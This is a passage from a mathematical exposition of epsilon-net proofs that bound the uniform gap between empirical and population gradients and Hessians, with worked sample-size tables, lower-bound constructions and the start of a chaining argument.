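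Let L(z) be the smallest Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient in θ for the example z, and suppose only that its mean L̄ = E[L(z)] is finite. The population gradient then changes by at most L̄ε between θ and its net point. The empirical gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most the sample average of the L(zᵢ), which is random with mean L̄. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2L̄/δ with probability at most δ/2. Otherwise, the empirical gradient changes by at most 2L̄ε/δ between θ and its net point.

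To keep this small, ε has to shrink in proportion to δ, which adds about p·log(2/δ) to the logarithm of the net size. With p = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1,450. If L were fixed, the same δ would add only log(1/δ), about 14. Mei and colleagues use Markov's inequality this way, so the constant C in their bound τ√(Cp·log n/n) grows with log(1/δ). They assume smooth gradients only indirectly, by requiring that the Hessian of each example is Lipschitz in θ, with a constant whose mean is finite, and that the Hessian of R is bounded at one point. Both bounds may grow like a power of p, which adds only a multiple of log p for each parameter.

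The factor 1/δ in 2L̄/δ comes from Markov's inequality, and it disappears when L(z) has lighter tails. For p standard Gaussian features, the average of ‖xᵢ‖² over the sample exceeds 2p with probability at most exp(−0.15·np). With p = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is about e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so 2L̄ can replace 2L̄/δ.

Sattar and Oymak put the Lipschitz condition on ∇R̂ and ∇R themselves, and allow it to fail with a small probability. This can give a much smaller constant, because the Hessians of different examples point in different directions and partly average out. In linear regression with standard Gaussian features, one example's gradient changes at a rate of up to ‖x‖², which is around p, while the empirical gradient changes at a rate of at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, about 1.21 for p = 100 and n = 10,000. They find that a constant of 2 works except with probability 2·exp(−100p), provided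 n is at least a large enough multiple of p.

### Why the parameter set must be bounded

An unbounded set has no finite ε-net, because finitely many balls of radius ε cannot cover it. The method therefore needs a bounded set, but for some losses, such as the one in the Gaussian mean example, uniform concentration holds without one.

For other losses the conclusion itself fails. Take linear regression with the loss ½(y − θ·x)² and labels y = θ*·x + w, where the features x have mean zero and covariance Σ, and the noise w has mean zero and is independent of x. The two gradients are

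∇R(θ) = Σ(θ − θ*),  ∇R̂(θ) = Σ̂(θ − θ*) − (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

where Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The gap at θ is therefore the length of

(Σ̂ − Σ)(θ − θ*) − (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

The second term does not depend on θ. The first grows in proportion to the distance from θ*, in every direction that Σ̂ − Σ does not send to zero, so the supremum of the gap over all θ is infinite unless Σ̂ = Σ. With p = 100, n = 10,000, Σ = I and label noise of standard deviation 1, the second term has length about 0.1, while the first has length about 0.21 per unit of distance in the worst direction. At distance 100 in that direction, the gap is about 21.

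The empirical gradient can still be useful there, because the population gradient at distance 100 has length 100. Its relative error is about a fifth at every distance from θ* except those so small that label noise dominates. A single bound on G doesn't reflect this, but Sattar and Oymak's bound does, because it grows with the distance from θ*. They prove it by *peeling*, which divides a ball around θ* into shells, each with an outer radius a constant factor larger than the last. Within one shell the noise level σ₀ + K‖θ − θ*‖ varies by at most a constant factor, so each shell gets its own net and its own bound. The number of shells and the failure probability both grow only like log(Kr/σ₀).

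The theorem applies to a trained parameter θ̂ only if ‖θ̂‖ ≤ r, which is easy to check after training. If no r is known in advance, we can apply the theorem at radii 1, 2, 4, … with failure probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8, …. These probabilities sum to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and we can use the bound for the smallest ball that contains θ̂.

### Sets smaller than a ball

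The volume argument works for any set K if the volume of the larger ball is replaced by the volume of K enlarged by ε/2. But it can greatly overestimate the number of points needed to cover a nearly flat set. If K is a ball of radius r inside a k-dimensional subspace, it has a net of (1 + 2r/ε)ᵏ points, whatever p is. Several common constraints on parameters also give sets with far smaller nets than the full ball's.

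*Sparse vectors* have at most s non-zero coordinates. For each choice of s coordinates, the vectors of length at most r form an s-dimensional ball. There are at most (ep/s)ˢ choices, so the whole set has a net of at most (ep/s)ˢ·(1 + 2r/ε)ˢ points. The logarithm of this bound depends on the ambient dimension p only through the term s log(ep/s).

The *ℓ1 ball* of radius r contains the vectors whose absolute coordinates add up to at most r. Every θ in it is a weighted average of the ball's 2p corners, the vectors with a single non-zero coordinate equal to r or −r. If we draw k corners independently, with those weights as probabilities, their average has mean θ, and its expected squared distance from θ is at most r²/k. So at least one average of k corners lies within r/√k of θ. When k is r²/ε² rounded up, these averages form an ε-net of at most (2p)ᵏ points. *Appetizer Using Probability to Cover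 a Set* (Vershynin, 2026) uses this argument, called Maurey's empirical method, to bound covering numbers of polytopes.

The *low-rank matrices* are the d₁ × d₂ matrices θ of rank at most s, here with squared entries that sum to at most r². The singular value decomposition writes θ as a product of three factors with (d₁ + d₂ + 1)·s entries in total. Combining nets of spacing ε/3 for the three factors, each measured on a suitable scale, gives an ε-net of at most (9r/ε)^((d₁+d₂+1)s) matrices when ε ≤ r.

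For a million parameters and r = 1, the logarithms of these bounds are as follows:

| Parameter set | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | 3.04 million | 7.60 million |
| At most 100 non-zero coordinates | 1,330 | 1,780 |
| ℓ1 ball, by Maurey's method | 1,450 | 14.5 million |
| 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of rank at most 5 | 45,000 | 91,000 |

Maurey's bound for the ℓ1 ball grows like 1/ε², whereas the bounds for the other sets grow like log(1/ε). At the finer spacing it is worse than the bound for the Euclidean ball that contains the set, so it doesn't help a proof that needs a very fine net.

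A small parameter set does not by itself make G small, because the gap is still the length of a vector with p coordinates. Even at one fixed sparse θ, the gap is typically of order τ√(p/n) when the noise is spread over all coordinates, and the net of directions still contributes p·log 6. Sattar and Oymak expect their results to extend to sparse and ℓ1-constrained problems through adjusted covering numbers, but the adjustment has to restrict the directions as well as the parameters.

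Mei and colleagues' theorem for sparse problems bounds the error of the Hessian only at s-sparse θ and along s-sparse directions, for n at least of order s·log(np). For the gradient, it bounds only the inner product of the error with the difference between θ and the true parameter, divided by the ℓ1 norm of that difference. This bound is of order √(log(np)/n).

### The other ε-net

In computational geometry, "ε-net" usually has a different meaning. For a finite set X of points and a family of regions, such as all half-planes, an ε-net in the sense of Haussler and Welzl (1986) is a set of points that has at least one point in every region containing at least a fraction ε of X. For example, if X is 1,000 points on a line and the regions are intervals, every hundredth point forms a 0.1-net, because any interval that contains at least 100 of the points contains one of the chosen ten.

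Here ε is a fraction of the points, whereas in the covering argument it is a distance. The VC dimension v of the family is the size of the largest set of points from which its regions can pick out every subset. A random sample of order (v/ε)·log(1/ε) points is such a net with constant probability. This size grows roughly like 1/ε, whereas the size of a distance net for a p-dimensional ball grows like (1/ε)ᵖ.

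The two notions of net are closely related when the regions are balls. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, note that hitting every ball of a given radius is the same as covering the balls' centres. So a set that hits every ball of radius ε centred in the parameter set becomes an ε-net in the distance sense once any points outside the parameter set are moved inwards. Under the uniform distribution on the ball of radius r + ε, each of these small balls takes up a fraction (1 + r/ε)⁻ᵖ of the volume. A Haussler–Welzl net for that fraction has about (1 + r/ε)ᵖ points, up to factors polynomial in p and logarithmic in r/ε. The size is again exponential in p because each small ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as p grows.

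## The epsilon-net proof, step by step

The fixed-θ bound, the net and the smoothness condition combine into a bound on G with explicit constants. Suppose that

- the examples z₁, …, zₙ are independent draws from one distribution,
- the gradient noise at every θ in the ball of radius r is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ, and
- the loss is smooth with constant L on that ball.

Then, for any spacing ε ≤ r chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

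G ≤ 2Lε + τ·√(8(p·log(18r/ε) + log(1/δ))/n).

The term 2Lε bounds the error from replacing a parameter with its nearest net point. The square-root term bounds the gap at every net point at once. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) proves almost the same bound, without explicit constants, for a data set that many users contribute to. That bound holds for every user's own sample simultaneously, which adds only the logarithm of the number of users to log(1/δ), or about 14 for a million users.

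### Step 1: fix the net before seeing the data

We pick N points of the ball so that every θ in the ball lies within ε of one of them. By the volume argument, N ≤ (3r/ε)ᵖ points are enough. We also fix the 6ᵖ directions that bound the length of a vector to within a factor of two. Both choices depend only on p, r and ε.

This step needs a bounded parameter set, because only a bounded set has a finite net. Some proofs show beforehand that training cannot leave the set, so there is no need to check the norm of θ̂ afterwards. *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) uses a uniform bound on the risk itself to show that the empirical risk on a sphere of large enough radius exceeds its value at the origin. Gradient descent that starts at the origin and takes small enough steps never raises the risk, so it cannot cross the sphere.

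Keeping the net points inside the parameter set is easy when the set is a ball, but *Wasserstein approximation of measures via orthogonal frames* (2026) needs a net of a curved set of systems of perpendicular axes. The proof describes this set by coordinates in a flat ball and covers that ball with smaller balls of radius ε/2. For each small ball that meets the set, it keeps one point that lies in both. Two points in the same small ball are at most ε apart, so the kept points form an ε-net.

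### Step 2: split the gap into three terms

Let π(θ) be the net point nearest to θ. By the triangle inequality,

‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R̂(π(θ))‖ + ‖∇R̂(π(θ)) − ∇R(π(θ))‖ + ‖∇R(π(θ)) − ∇R(θ)‖.

The first term on the right, the empirical move, measures how much the empirical gradient changes between θ and the net point. The second, the net-point gap, measures the difference between the empirical and population gradients at the net point. The third, the population move, measures how much the population gradient changes between the net point and θ.

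The split requires only that both gradients exist, so each example can come from any distribution. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) uses the same split for data whose distribution drifts over time.

If θ is the trained parameter θ̂, then the net point π(θ̂) also depends on the data. The bound from step 4 still applies to it, because that bound holds at all the net points on a single event.

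### Step 3: bound the two moves by smoothness

The distance from θ to π(θ) is at most ε, so the empirical gradient and the population gradient each change by at most Lε between the two points. This bound holds for every possible sample, so it adds nothing to the failure probability.

Without a limit on how fast gradients change, a small gap at the net points would not guarantee a small gap at the points between them. For every sample, the sine loss of the first section has a parameter where the gap is almost 1, and a net that is too coarse can miss it. If the loss has a kink, the gradient can jump between θ and π(θ) no matter how close they are.

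However, the step needs less than full smoothness, because it compares gradients only at θ and π(θ), and their behavior over much shorter distances doesn't matter. *Wasserstein approximation of measures via orthogonal frames* handles a loss with kinks by replacing smoothness with a "coarsely Lipschitz" estimate, which limits how much the empirical subgradient can differ between a point and its nearest net point.

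The two gradients mostly change together, so bounding the change in their difference improves the argument further. *Some compact notations for concentration inequalities and user-friendly results* therefore starts from a crude bound on the smoothness of ∇R̂ − ∇R.

### Step 4: bound the gap at every net point

If the gap at a net point is at least s, then the average noise there has a projection of at least s/2 on one of the 6ᵖ directions. For one net point and one direction, the fixed-θ bound gives this a probability of at most exp(−ns²/(8τ²)). There are at most (3r/ε)ᵖ · 6ᵖ = (18r/ε)ᵖ pairs of a net point and a direction. By the union bound,

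P(some net-point gap is at least s) ≤ (18r/ε)ᵖ · exp(−ns²/(8τ²)).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives s = τ√(8(p log(18r/ε) + log(1/δ))/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every net point is below s. When this holds, the gap at every θ in the ball is below 2Lε + s, which proves the theorem.

This step uses most of the assumptions. The sub-Gaussian condition makes the failure probability exponentially small in n. If we assumed only finite variance, n would have to grow in proportion to the size of the net.

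The examples must also be independent. A sample of 1,000 distinct examples, each repeated ten times, has n = 10,000 but is only as informative as 1,000 examples. The examples can, however, come from different distributions with a common τ, in which case the same calculation bounds the distance from ∇R̂ to the average of their expected gradients.

The union bound does not require independence between net points, so it applies even though the gaps at neighbouring points are nearly equal. But it ignores this similarity and adds the failure probabilities of all the points as if no two failures could overlap.

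### Step 5: choose the spacing

A coarser net makes 2Lε larger and the square root smaller. For τ = L = r = 1, p = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives:

| Spacing ε | 2Lε | Square-root term | Bound on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

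The best spacing is 0.028, but any spacing from 0.001 to 0.1 gives a bound within 15% of the best one. Even a spacing of one millionth gives a bound only 1.5 times as large as the best.

Setting ε = (τ/L)√(p/n), when this is at most r, makes the two terms comparable up to a logarithm:

G ≤ τ√(p/n) · (2 + √(8·log(18(rL/τ)√(n/p)) + 8·log(1/δ)/p)).

*Learning with User-Level Privacy* uses this spacing up to a constant factor. The logarithm then contains n/p instead of n, so the logarithmic factor stays fixed if n grows in proportion to p and rL/τ is fixed. *Wasserstein approximation of measures via orthogonal frames* takes ε = 1/√n, which adds ½·log n per free parameter to the logarithm of the net size.

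The Gaussian mean example satisfies the conditions with τ = L = 1, and its true gap is about 0.1 everywhere, so the best bound in the table is nearly eight times too large. Part of the excess comes from the direction net. Replacing it with the length bound of Liu and colleagues changes the theorem to

G ≤ 2Lε + τ(√p + √(2(p·log(3r/ε) + log(1/δ))))/√n,

which gives 0.46 at ε = 0.015. Most of the rest comes from the union over net points, which this example doesn't need.

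We can optimise ε even though it must be chosen in advance. The right side of the theorem doesn't depend on the data, so we can find the best ε from p, n, r, τ, L and δ before drawing the sample. If we estimate L or τ from the same sample, the bound becomes random and the theorem no longer applies as stated. We then also need a probability guarantee for the estimates.

### Common confusions about the net

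The net is enormous, but each failure probability is small enough to offset its size. With ε = 0.1 in the example above, there are up to 180¹⁰⁰, or about 10²²⁵, pairs of a net point and a direction. At s = 0.65, each pair fails with probability of about 10⁻²²⁷, so the failure probabilities sum to about 0.01. The size of the net grows exponentially with p, but the failure probability shrinks exponentially with n, so a large enough n makes the sum small.

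The net has too many points for any computer to store, but nobody has to build it because the training algorithm never uses it. Neither G nor the trained parameter depends on ε, which appears only in the bound.

The net must be independent of the sample. The fixed-θ bound doesn't hold at points chosen using the sample, such as the trained parameter θ̂ or points concentrated where training went, even though such a net would seem to need far fewer points. In the sine example, a single point that depends on the sample has a gap above 0.998. Hoeffding's inequality, applied as if that point were fixed, would give a gap of at most 0.033 with probability 0.99 for n = 10,000. A net built from a separate, independent sample is valid because it can be treated as fixed with respect to the main sample.

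The mistake can be hard to spot. A lemma in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) bounds the fraction of examples for which (θ·x)² exceeds a threshold, over all unit vectors θ. The proof counts the ways some θ can split the sample into examples above and below the threshold, then takes a union bound over these splits, using Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed θ. But the splits depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. The lemma still holds because the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality gives a bound of the same order. The proof of that inequality avoids the problem by comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution and counting splits of the two together.

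### The 2016 theorem for gradients and Hessians

The fixed constant L is the most restrictive condition of the clean theorem, and Mei and colleagues do without it. Their theorem also bounds the error in the Hessian. It has three assumptions about the ball of radius r:

- *Gradient noise.* At every θ, the gradient noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ.
- *Hessian noise.* At every θ and for every unit vector v, the variable X = ⟨v, (∇²ℓ(θ; z) − ∇²R(θ))v⟩ satisfies E[exp(|X|/τ²)] ≤ 2. This makes X sub-exponential with a scale of order τ².
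- *Hessian regularity.* The Hessian of each example is Lipschitz in θ with a constant J(z), whose mean is at most J\*. At one point θ\* of the ball, the largest absolute eigenvalue of ∇²R is at most H. Moreover, H ≤ τ²pᵃ and J\* ≤ τ³pᵃ for some constant a.

The powers of τ keep the units consistent. The gradient has units of 1/θ, the Hessian 1/θ², and the Hessian's rate of change 1/θ³. So τ has units of 1/θ, which makes rτ dimensionless and unchanged when the parameters are rescaled.

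Let C = C₀·max(a, log(rτ/δ), 1), where C₀ is a universal constant. If n ≥ Cp·log p, then each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

sup ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ τ√(Cp·log n/n),

sup ‖∇²R̂(θ) − ∇²R(θ)‖ ≤ τ²√(Cp·log n/n).

Both suprema are over the ball, and the norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue.

### Markov's inequality in place of a fixed L

The proof for gradients keeps steps 1, 2 and 4, and replaces step 3 with the Markov argument of the previous section. Let D\* be the mean of the largest norm that ∇²R̂ has anywhere in the ball. Between θ and its net point, the population gradient changes by at most D\*ε, and the empirical gradient by at most 2D\*ε/δ except with probability δ/2. Giving the other half of δ to step 4 yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

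G ≤ D\*ε(1 + 2/δ) + τ√(8(p·log(18r/ε) + log(2/δ))/n).

The Hessian assumptions bound D\*. The Hessian of R at θ\* is at most H. Every point of the ball is within 2r of θ\*, so moving there from θ\* changes the empirical Hessian by at most 2rJ\* on average. Mei and colleagues therefore take D\* ≤ H + 2rJ\*. Strictly, the bound should also include the sampling noise of the Hessian at θ\*, which is at most of order pτ². Omitting it is harmless because D\* matters only inside a logarithm once ε is small.

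The proof uses ε = δτ/(6D\*np), with H + 2rJ\* in place of D\*. The factor δ cancels the 1/δ from Markov's inequality, so D\*ε(1 + 2/δ) is at most τ/(2np), which is negligible next to τ√(p/n). A spacing of δ(τ/D\*)√(p/n) would also have worked. The chosen spacing is finer by a factor of 6p√(pn), or 600,000 in the running example, which adds about 13 per parameter to the logarithm of the net size. Any spacing that shrinks like a power of 1/(np) gives the same rate, and 1/(np) keeps the algebra short.

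With this choice,

log(18r/ε) = log n + log p + log(1/δ) + log(108rD\*/τ).

The square-root term multiplies this expression by p. The last logarithm is at most of order log p for fixed rτ, because we assume that H and J\* grow no faster than a power of p. The condition n ≥ Cp·log p ensures that log p is at most log n, which is its only use in the gradient half of the theorem. The constant C absorbs all the remaining terms.

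This is how δ enters C, but the final form of the theorem makes the dependence on δ look worse than it is. The proof gives p(log n + log(1/δ)), up to the other terms, and absorbing log(1/δ) into C replaces this sum with a product. When δ = 1/n, the sum is only twice its value without the log(1/δ) term.

Mei and colleagues also split the target t evenly, with t/3 for each of the three terms. The projections at the net points must then stay below t/6, which puts nt²/(72τ²) in the exponent (they write 144, which is valid but weaker). The clean theorem has 8 instead of 72 because it gives nearly all of the target to the net-point gap. The even split therefore loosens the bound by a factor of three.

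### Truncation instead of Markov

Markov's inequality uses only the mean of the smoothness constant. If extreme examples are rare enough, a proof can instead assume smoothness only on a high-probability event. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) states such a lemma for sub-exponential quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, all the samples fall in a region where one Lipschitz constant L is valid. The proof then takes a net of spacing γ/(64L), applies Bernstein's inequality at its points, and takes a union bound with total failure probability at most δ/2. Expected values still include the part of the distribution outside the region, so the lemma needs a separate bound on its contribution.

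Suppose again that there are 100 standard Gaussian features and that the gradient can change at a rate of up to ‖x‖². For n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, every ‖xᵢ‖² is below about 273 with probability at least 1 − δ/4, whereas Markov's inequality gives only a bound of 2 × 10⁸ on the average rate. The truncated proof can therefore use a spacing about 700,000 times larger, which reduces the logarithm of the net size by about 1,350.

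Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, truncate in a similar way to analyse how a small transformer learns to estimate the centre of a distribution. Each training example is a task made up of a sample of numbers and the centre the model should report. They set aside tasks on which the centre or the model's internal estimates are far from typical. The remaining gradient terms are bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over a net control how far their average is from its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, no training task has to be set aside, and excluding such tasks has a negligible effect on the expectation. They state that all their nets are deterministic.

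Their bound also shrinks with the gradient. The weights that combine the model's estimates can approach 0 or 1 during training. The gradient then becomes very small, and a fixed error bound would soon exceed it. They divide the gradient by a factor that measures this shrinkage before building the net, which controls the relative error. This factor also depends on θ, so its rate of change enters the Lipschitz constant.

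### The parallel proof for Hessians

The Hessian proof follows the same steps, with matrices in place of vectors. To bound the norm of a symmetric matrix M, take a net of the unit ball with spacing 1/4. Some unit vector u satisfies |⟨u, Mu⟩| = ‖M‖, and some net vector v lies within 1/4 of u. Then

⟨u, Mu⟩ − ⟨v, Mv⟩ = ⟨u − v, Mu⟩ + ⟨v, M(u − v)⟩,

and each term on the right is at most ‖M‖/4 in size. So |⟨v, Mv⟩| ≥ ‖M‖/2, and the norm is at most twice the largest |⟨v, Mv⟩| over the net. A net of spacing 1/2, which was enough for vectors, fails here because v enters twice and the two errors could add up to the whole norm. The finer net has at most 12ᵖ vectors.

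For fixed θ and v, ⟨v, (∇²R̂(θ) − ∇²R(θ))v⟩ is an average of independent sub-exponential variables. By Bernstein's inequality, its absolute value exceeds t/6 with probability at most 2·exp(−c·n·min(t²/τ⁴, t/τ²)), where c is a universal constant. A union bound over the (3r/ε)ᵖ net points and the 12ᵖ vectors multiplies this probability by (36r/ε)ᵖ. Let A = (p·log(36r/ε) + log(4/δ))/n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the Hessian error at every net point is at most a constant times τ²·max(√A, A).

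The sample size condition n ≥ Cp·log p keeps A at most of order 1, so √A determines the rate. With fewer examples, the linear term would dominate. Moving from θ to its net point changes each example's Hessian by at most J(z)ε, where the net spacing ε is δτ²/(6J\*np). The proof applies Markov's inequality to the average of J(z), whose mean is at most J\*.

*Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) still follows this scheme, with Bernstein's inequality on a net of pairs. Matrix Bernstein inequalities instead bound the norm of a random matrix average at a fixed θ directly, with a factor of 2p in place of 2·12ᵖ. For p = 100, the logarithm of this factor falls from 249 to 5. The net of parameters still contributes p·log(3r/ε), so the overall rate does not improve. *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood* (2025) proves a matrix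 Bernstein inequality that holds uniformly over the parameters and applies it to the branch lengths of an evolutionary tree. By Weyl's inequality, an error of h in the Hessian moves each eigenvalue by at most h. The expected log-likelihood is strongly concave near the true lengths, so the log-likelihood of a large enough sample is concave there too.

The Hessian half gives information that a gradient bound cannot. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example. The population risk is −t², and the empirical risk is −t² + m|t|, where m is the average of n standard Gaussian numbers. The two derivatives differ by |m|, which is of order 1/√n, at every t other than zero. The population risk has its maximum at zero, but when m is positive, which happens with probability 1/2 for any n, the empirical risk has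 a local minimum there. The example violates the Hessian assumptions because |t| has a kink at zero.

Mei and colleagues note that their condition on n is optimal apart from the logarithm. In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) remove the logarithm for a result weaker than a one-to-one match between the stationary points of R̂ and R. They study Gaussian features and smooth losses that depend on θ only through θ·x, with n/p approaching a constant. Instead of a net, they use the Kac–Rice formula, which expresses the expected number of local minima of a random function as an integral. They show that when n/p exceeds an explicit constant, local minima without the predicted properties are exponentially unlikely. This result gives the exact limits of the training and estimation errors, whereas uniform convergence gives only upper bounds.

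## How many samples the bound requires

The bound on G is a sum of two terms, and the simplest way to keep the sum below a target t is to allow each term t/2. The smoothness term 2Lε equals t/2 when ε = t/(4L). With that spacing, the square-root term is at most t/2 as soon as

n ≥ 32τ²(p·log(72rL/t) + log(1/δ))/t².

The formula holds for t ≤ 4Lr, so that ε ≤ r. The number of samples it requires depends only on p, δ and two ratios, τ/t and rL/t, which measure the noise and the largest change of a gradient across the ball, each relative to the target t.

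### Worked sample sizes

If r = L = τ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.1, then 32/t² is 3,200 and the logarithm of 720 is 6.58. For p = 10, the formula requires 3,200 × (65.8 + 3.0), or about 220,000 examples. For p = 1,000, it requires about 21 million.

Much of that requirement is unnecessary, because the even split gives half the target to the smoothness term, which a finer net would shrink. The spacing that minimises n is about 0.0027, and the smoothness term then uses only 5% of the target. The logarithm per parameter rises from 6.6 to 8.8, but the square-root term can be almost twice as large, so the requirement for p = 1,000 falls to 7.9 million. The table compares this with other ways of counting.

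| What is bounded, and how | n for p = 10 | n for p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| G, spacing t/(4L) | 220,000 | 21 million |
| G, best spacing | 81,000 | 7.9 million |
| G, best spacing, length bound instead of direction net | 26,000 | 2.5 million |
| Gap at one fixed θ, direction net | 17,000 | 1.4 million |
| Gap at one fixed θ, length bound | 3,100 | 116,000 |
| Exact requirement for the Gaussian mean example | 1,800 | 107,000 |

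The length bound comes from Liu, Power and Chen and does not use the 6ᵖ directions. At a fixed θ it is within 10% of the exact requirement for p = 1,000, so the increase from 116,000 to 2.5 million samples, a factor of about 22, is a fair measure of what uniformity adds in this proof.

The formula reacts very differently to its inputs. For p = 1,000:

- Halving t multiplies n by 4.4.
- Doubling τ multiplies n by 4.
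- Making L a thousand times larger roughly doubles n.
- Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds 35,000 examples, less than 0.2%.

The number of parameters is what hurts, since n is nearly proportional to p. At this accuracy each parameter costs thousands of examples.

### When the factor p is unavoidable

Suppose the gradient noise has variance τ² in every direction. The expected squared gap between the empirical and population gradients at any fixed θ is then exactly pτ²/n, so reducing the gap to t at even one parameter vector chosen in advance takes about pτ²/t² examples. For p = 1,000, τ = 1 and t = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples. The dependence on p is therefore unavoidable here, and requiring the bound to hold at every θ in the parameter set adds only a logarithmic factor.

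That logarithm can also be necessary. The loss sin(kθz)/(kz) from the first section, with z uniform between 1 and 2, has derivative cos(kθz). At the points θ = 2πq/k, for q = 1, 2, …, N, these cosines are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1/2. For large n, their sample averages therefore behave like N independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1/√(2n), and the largest is about √(log N/n). With n = 10,000 and a million such points in the ball, the gap is typically 0.007 at a point picked in advance and about 0.035 at the worst point.

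To get p parameters, add up p copies of this loss, each with its own coordinate of θ and its own independent z. Coordinate j of the gradient depends only on θⱼ, so we can look for the worst value of each coordinate separately. Letting every coordinate range up to r/√p keeps θ inside the ball. The result is

G ≈ √(p·log N/n), with N = rL/(4π√p),

because L = 2k. The noise here is sub-Gaussian with τ = 1. So if rL/τ is at least of order p, a factor of order log(rL/τ) in the sample size is a property of the problem and not of the proof.

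If gradients are bounded, so that the noise vector never has length above M, the gap at a fixed θ is at most M√(2·log(2/δ)/n) in any dimension. With M = 1 and the same t and δ, about 740 examples suffice. A union bound over the net replaces log(2/δ) with p·log(3r/ε) + log(2/δ), which raises the requirement to 1.6 million for p = 1,000. Only the net introduces p here, so the dependence on p might be an artifact of the proof.

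Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gives a construction in which p has to enter. It starts from a set W of unit vectors, all of whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. In p dimensions such a set can have at least 2^(p/6) members. Each example z is a random subset of W that contains each vector with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the loss is

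ℓ(θ; z) = Σ max(⟨w, θ⟩ − 7/8, 0)², summed over the vectors w in the subset.

Each term is zero except on a small cap of the unit ball around w. The caps do not overlap, so at most one term is nonzero at any θ. The loss is convex and smooth with L = 2, and its gradient has length at most 1/4.

At θ = w, a single example has gradient w/4 if its subset contains w and 0 if not, so the population gradient is w/8. A given w is missing from all n subsets with probability only 2⁻ⁿ, but there are at least 2^(p/6) choices of w. If n ≤ p/6, then with probability above 1/2 at least one of them appears in no subset. At that vector the empirical gradient is zero, so the gap between it and the population gradient is 1/8, half the length of the longest possible gradient. By comparison, with p = 6,000 and n = 1,000, the gap at a w chosen in advance would typically be only 0.004.

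As n grows, the worst gap shrinks only at the usual 1/√n rate. If a fraction f of the subsets contains w, the gap at w is |f − 1/2|/4. The largest of 2^(p/6) independent fluctuations of this kind is about 0.06·√(p/n) when n is much larger than p. So even with bounded gradients, n must in general be of order p/t² for small t. Feldman proves the same order for the risk, using a related non-smooth loss. Lower bounds for the risk always carry over to gradients, because R̂ − R changes by at most rG between the origin and any point of the ball. If G is small, the risks are therefore uniformly close up to a constant shift.

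Writing down one of these losses takes 2^(p/6) bits, which makes them look artificial. Feldman also builds a non-smooth version from an error-correcting code, with only p/2 different losses, each computable in time proportional to p. With p/4 examples, some exact minimiser of the training loss still has a population risk that exceeds the optimum by a constant.

G is a supremum over the whole ball, so a lower bound on G need not apply to the parameter that a particular algorithm returns. Here the bad vector minimises the training loss, but so does the origin, where the population risk is also minimal, and gradient descent started at the origin never moves. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) gives a lower bound for a particular algorithm. In its construction, which is also convex, full-batch gradient descent runs for n steps of size about 1/√n, the tuning that suits the training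 loss. It needs at least order √p examples before its population risk is better than trivial. Earlier work had shown only that it needs log p. This dependence on dimension is weaker than for G.

Feldman's loss has independent noise in each of exponentially many regions. Losses with more structure need not have this property, and Foster and colleagues prove bounds that do not depend on p for some smooth models in which θ enters only through θ·x.

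### Removing log n by chaining

The bound of Mei and colleagues is of order τ√(p·log n/n). Ignoring the constant C and setting τ = 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 for p = 1,000 requires 1.4 million examples, compared with 100,000 for a bound of √(p/n). The clean theorem has a smaller logarithmic factor, but that factor still grows as the target t shrinks, because a smaller t needs a finer net.

The cosine example does not explain this growth, because its logarithm depends on rL/τ and not on n. The extra factor comes from the union bound, which does not use the fact that the gaps at neighbouring net points are nearly equal.

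*Chaining* bounds how much the gradient error D(θ) = ∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ) changes between nearby points. For two fixed points θ and θ′, the per-example gradient changes by at most L‖θ − θ′‖, so the projection of this change onto any unit vector lies in an interval of length 2L‖θ − θ′‖. By Hoeffding's lemma, the noise in the change is sub-Gaussian with parameter L‖θ − θ′‖. The fixed-θ bound then applies to D(θ) − D(θ′) with this parameter in place of τ, which gives a tighter bound when the points are close.

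Take a sequence of nets with spacings 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and link every point of each net to the nearest point of the coarser net before it. Any θ in the ball is the end of a chain of such links. The gap at θ is at most the gap at the chain's starting point, in the coarsest net, plus the lengths of the changes along the links. Each link is at most as long as the coarser spacing, so the finer nets have far more points but far less noise per link. For r = L = τ = 1, p = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the contributions are:

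| Net | Points | Noise parameter | Contribution to the bound on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing 0.1 | 21¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 | 196.8/√n |
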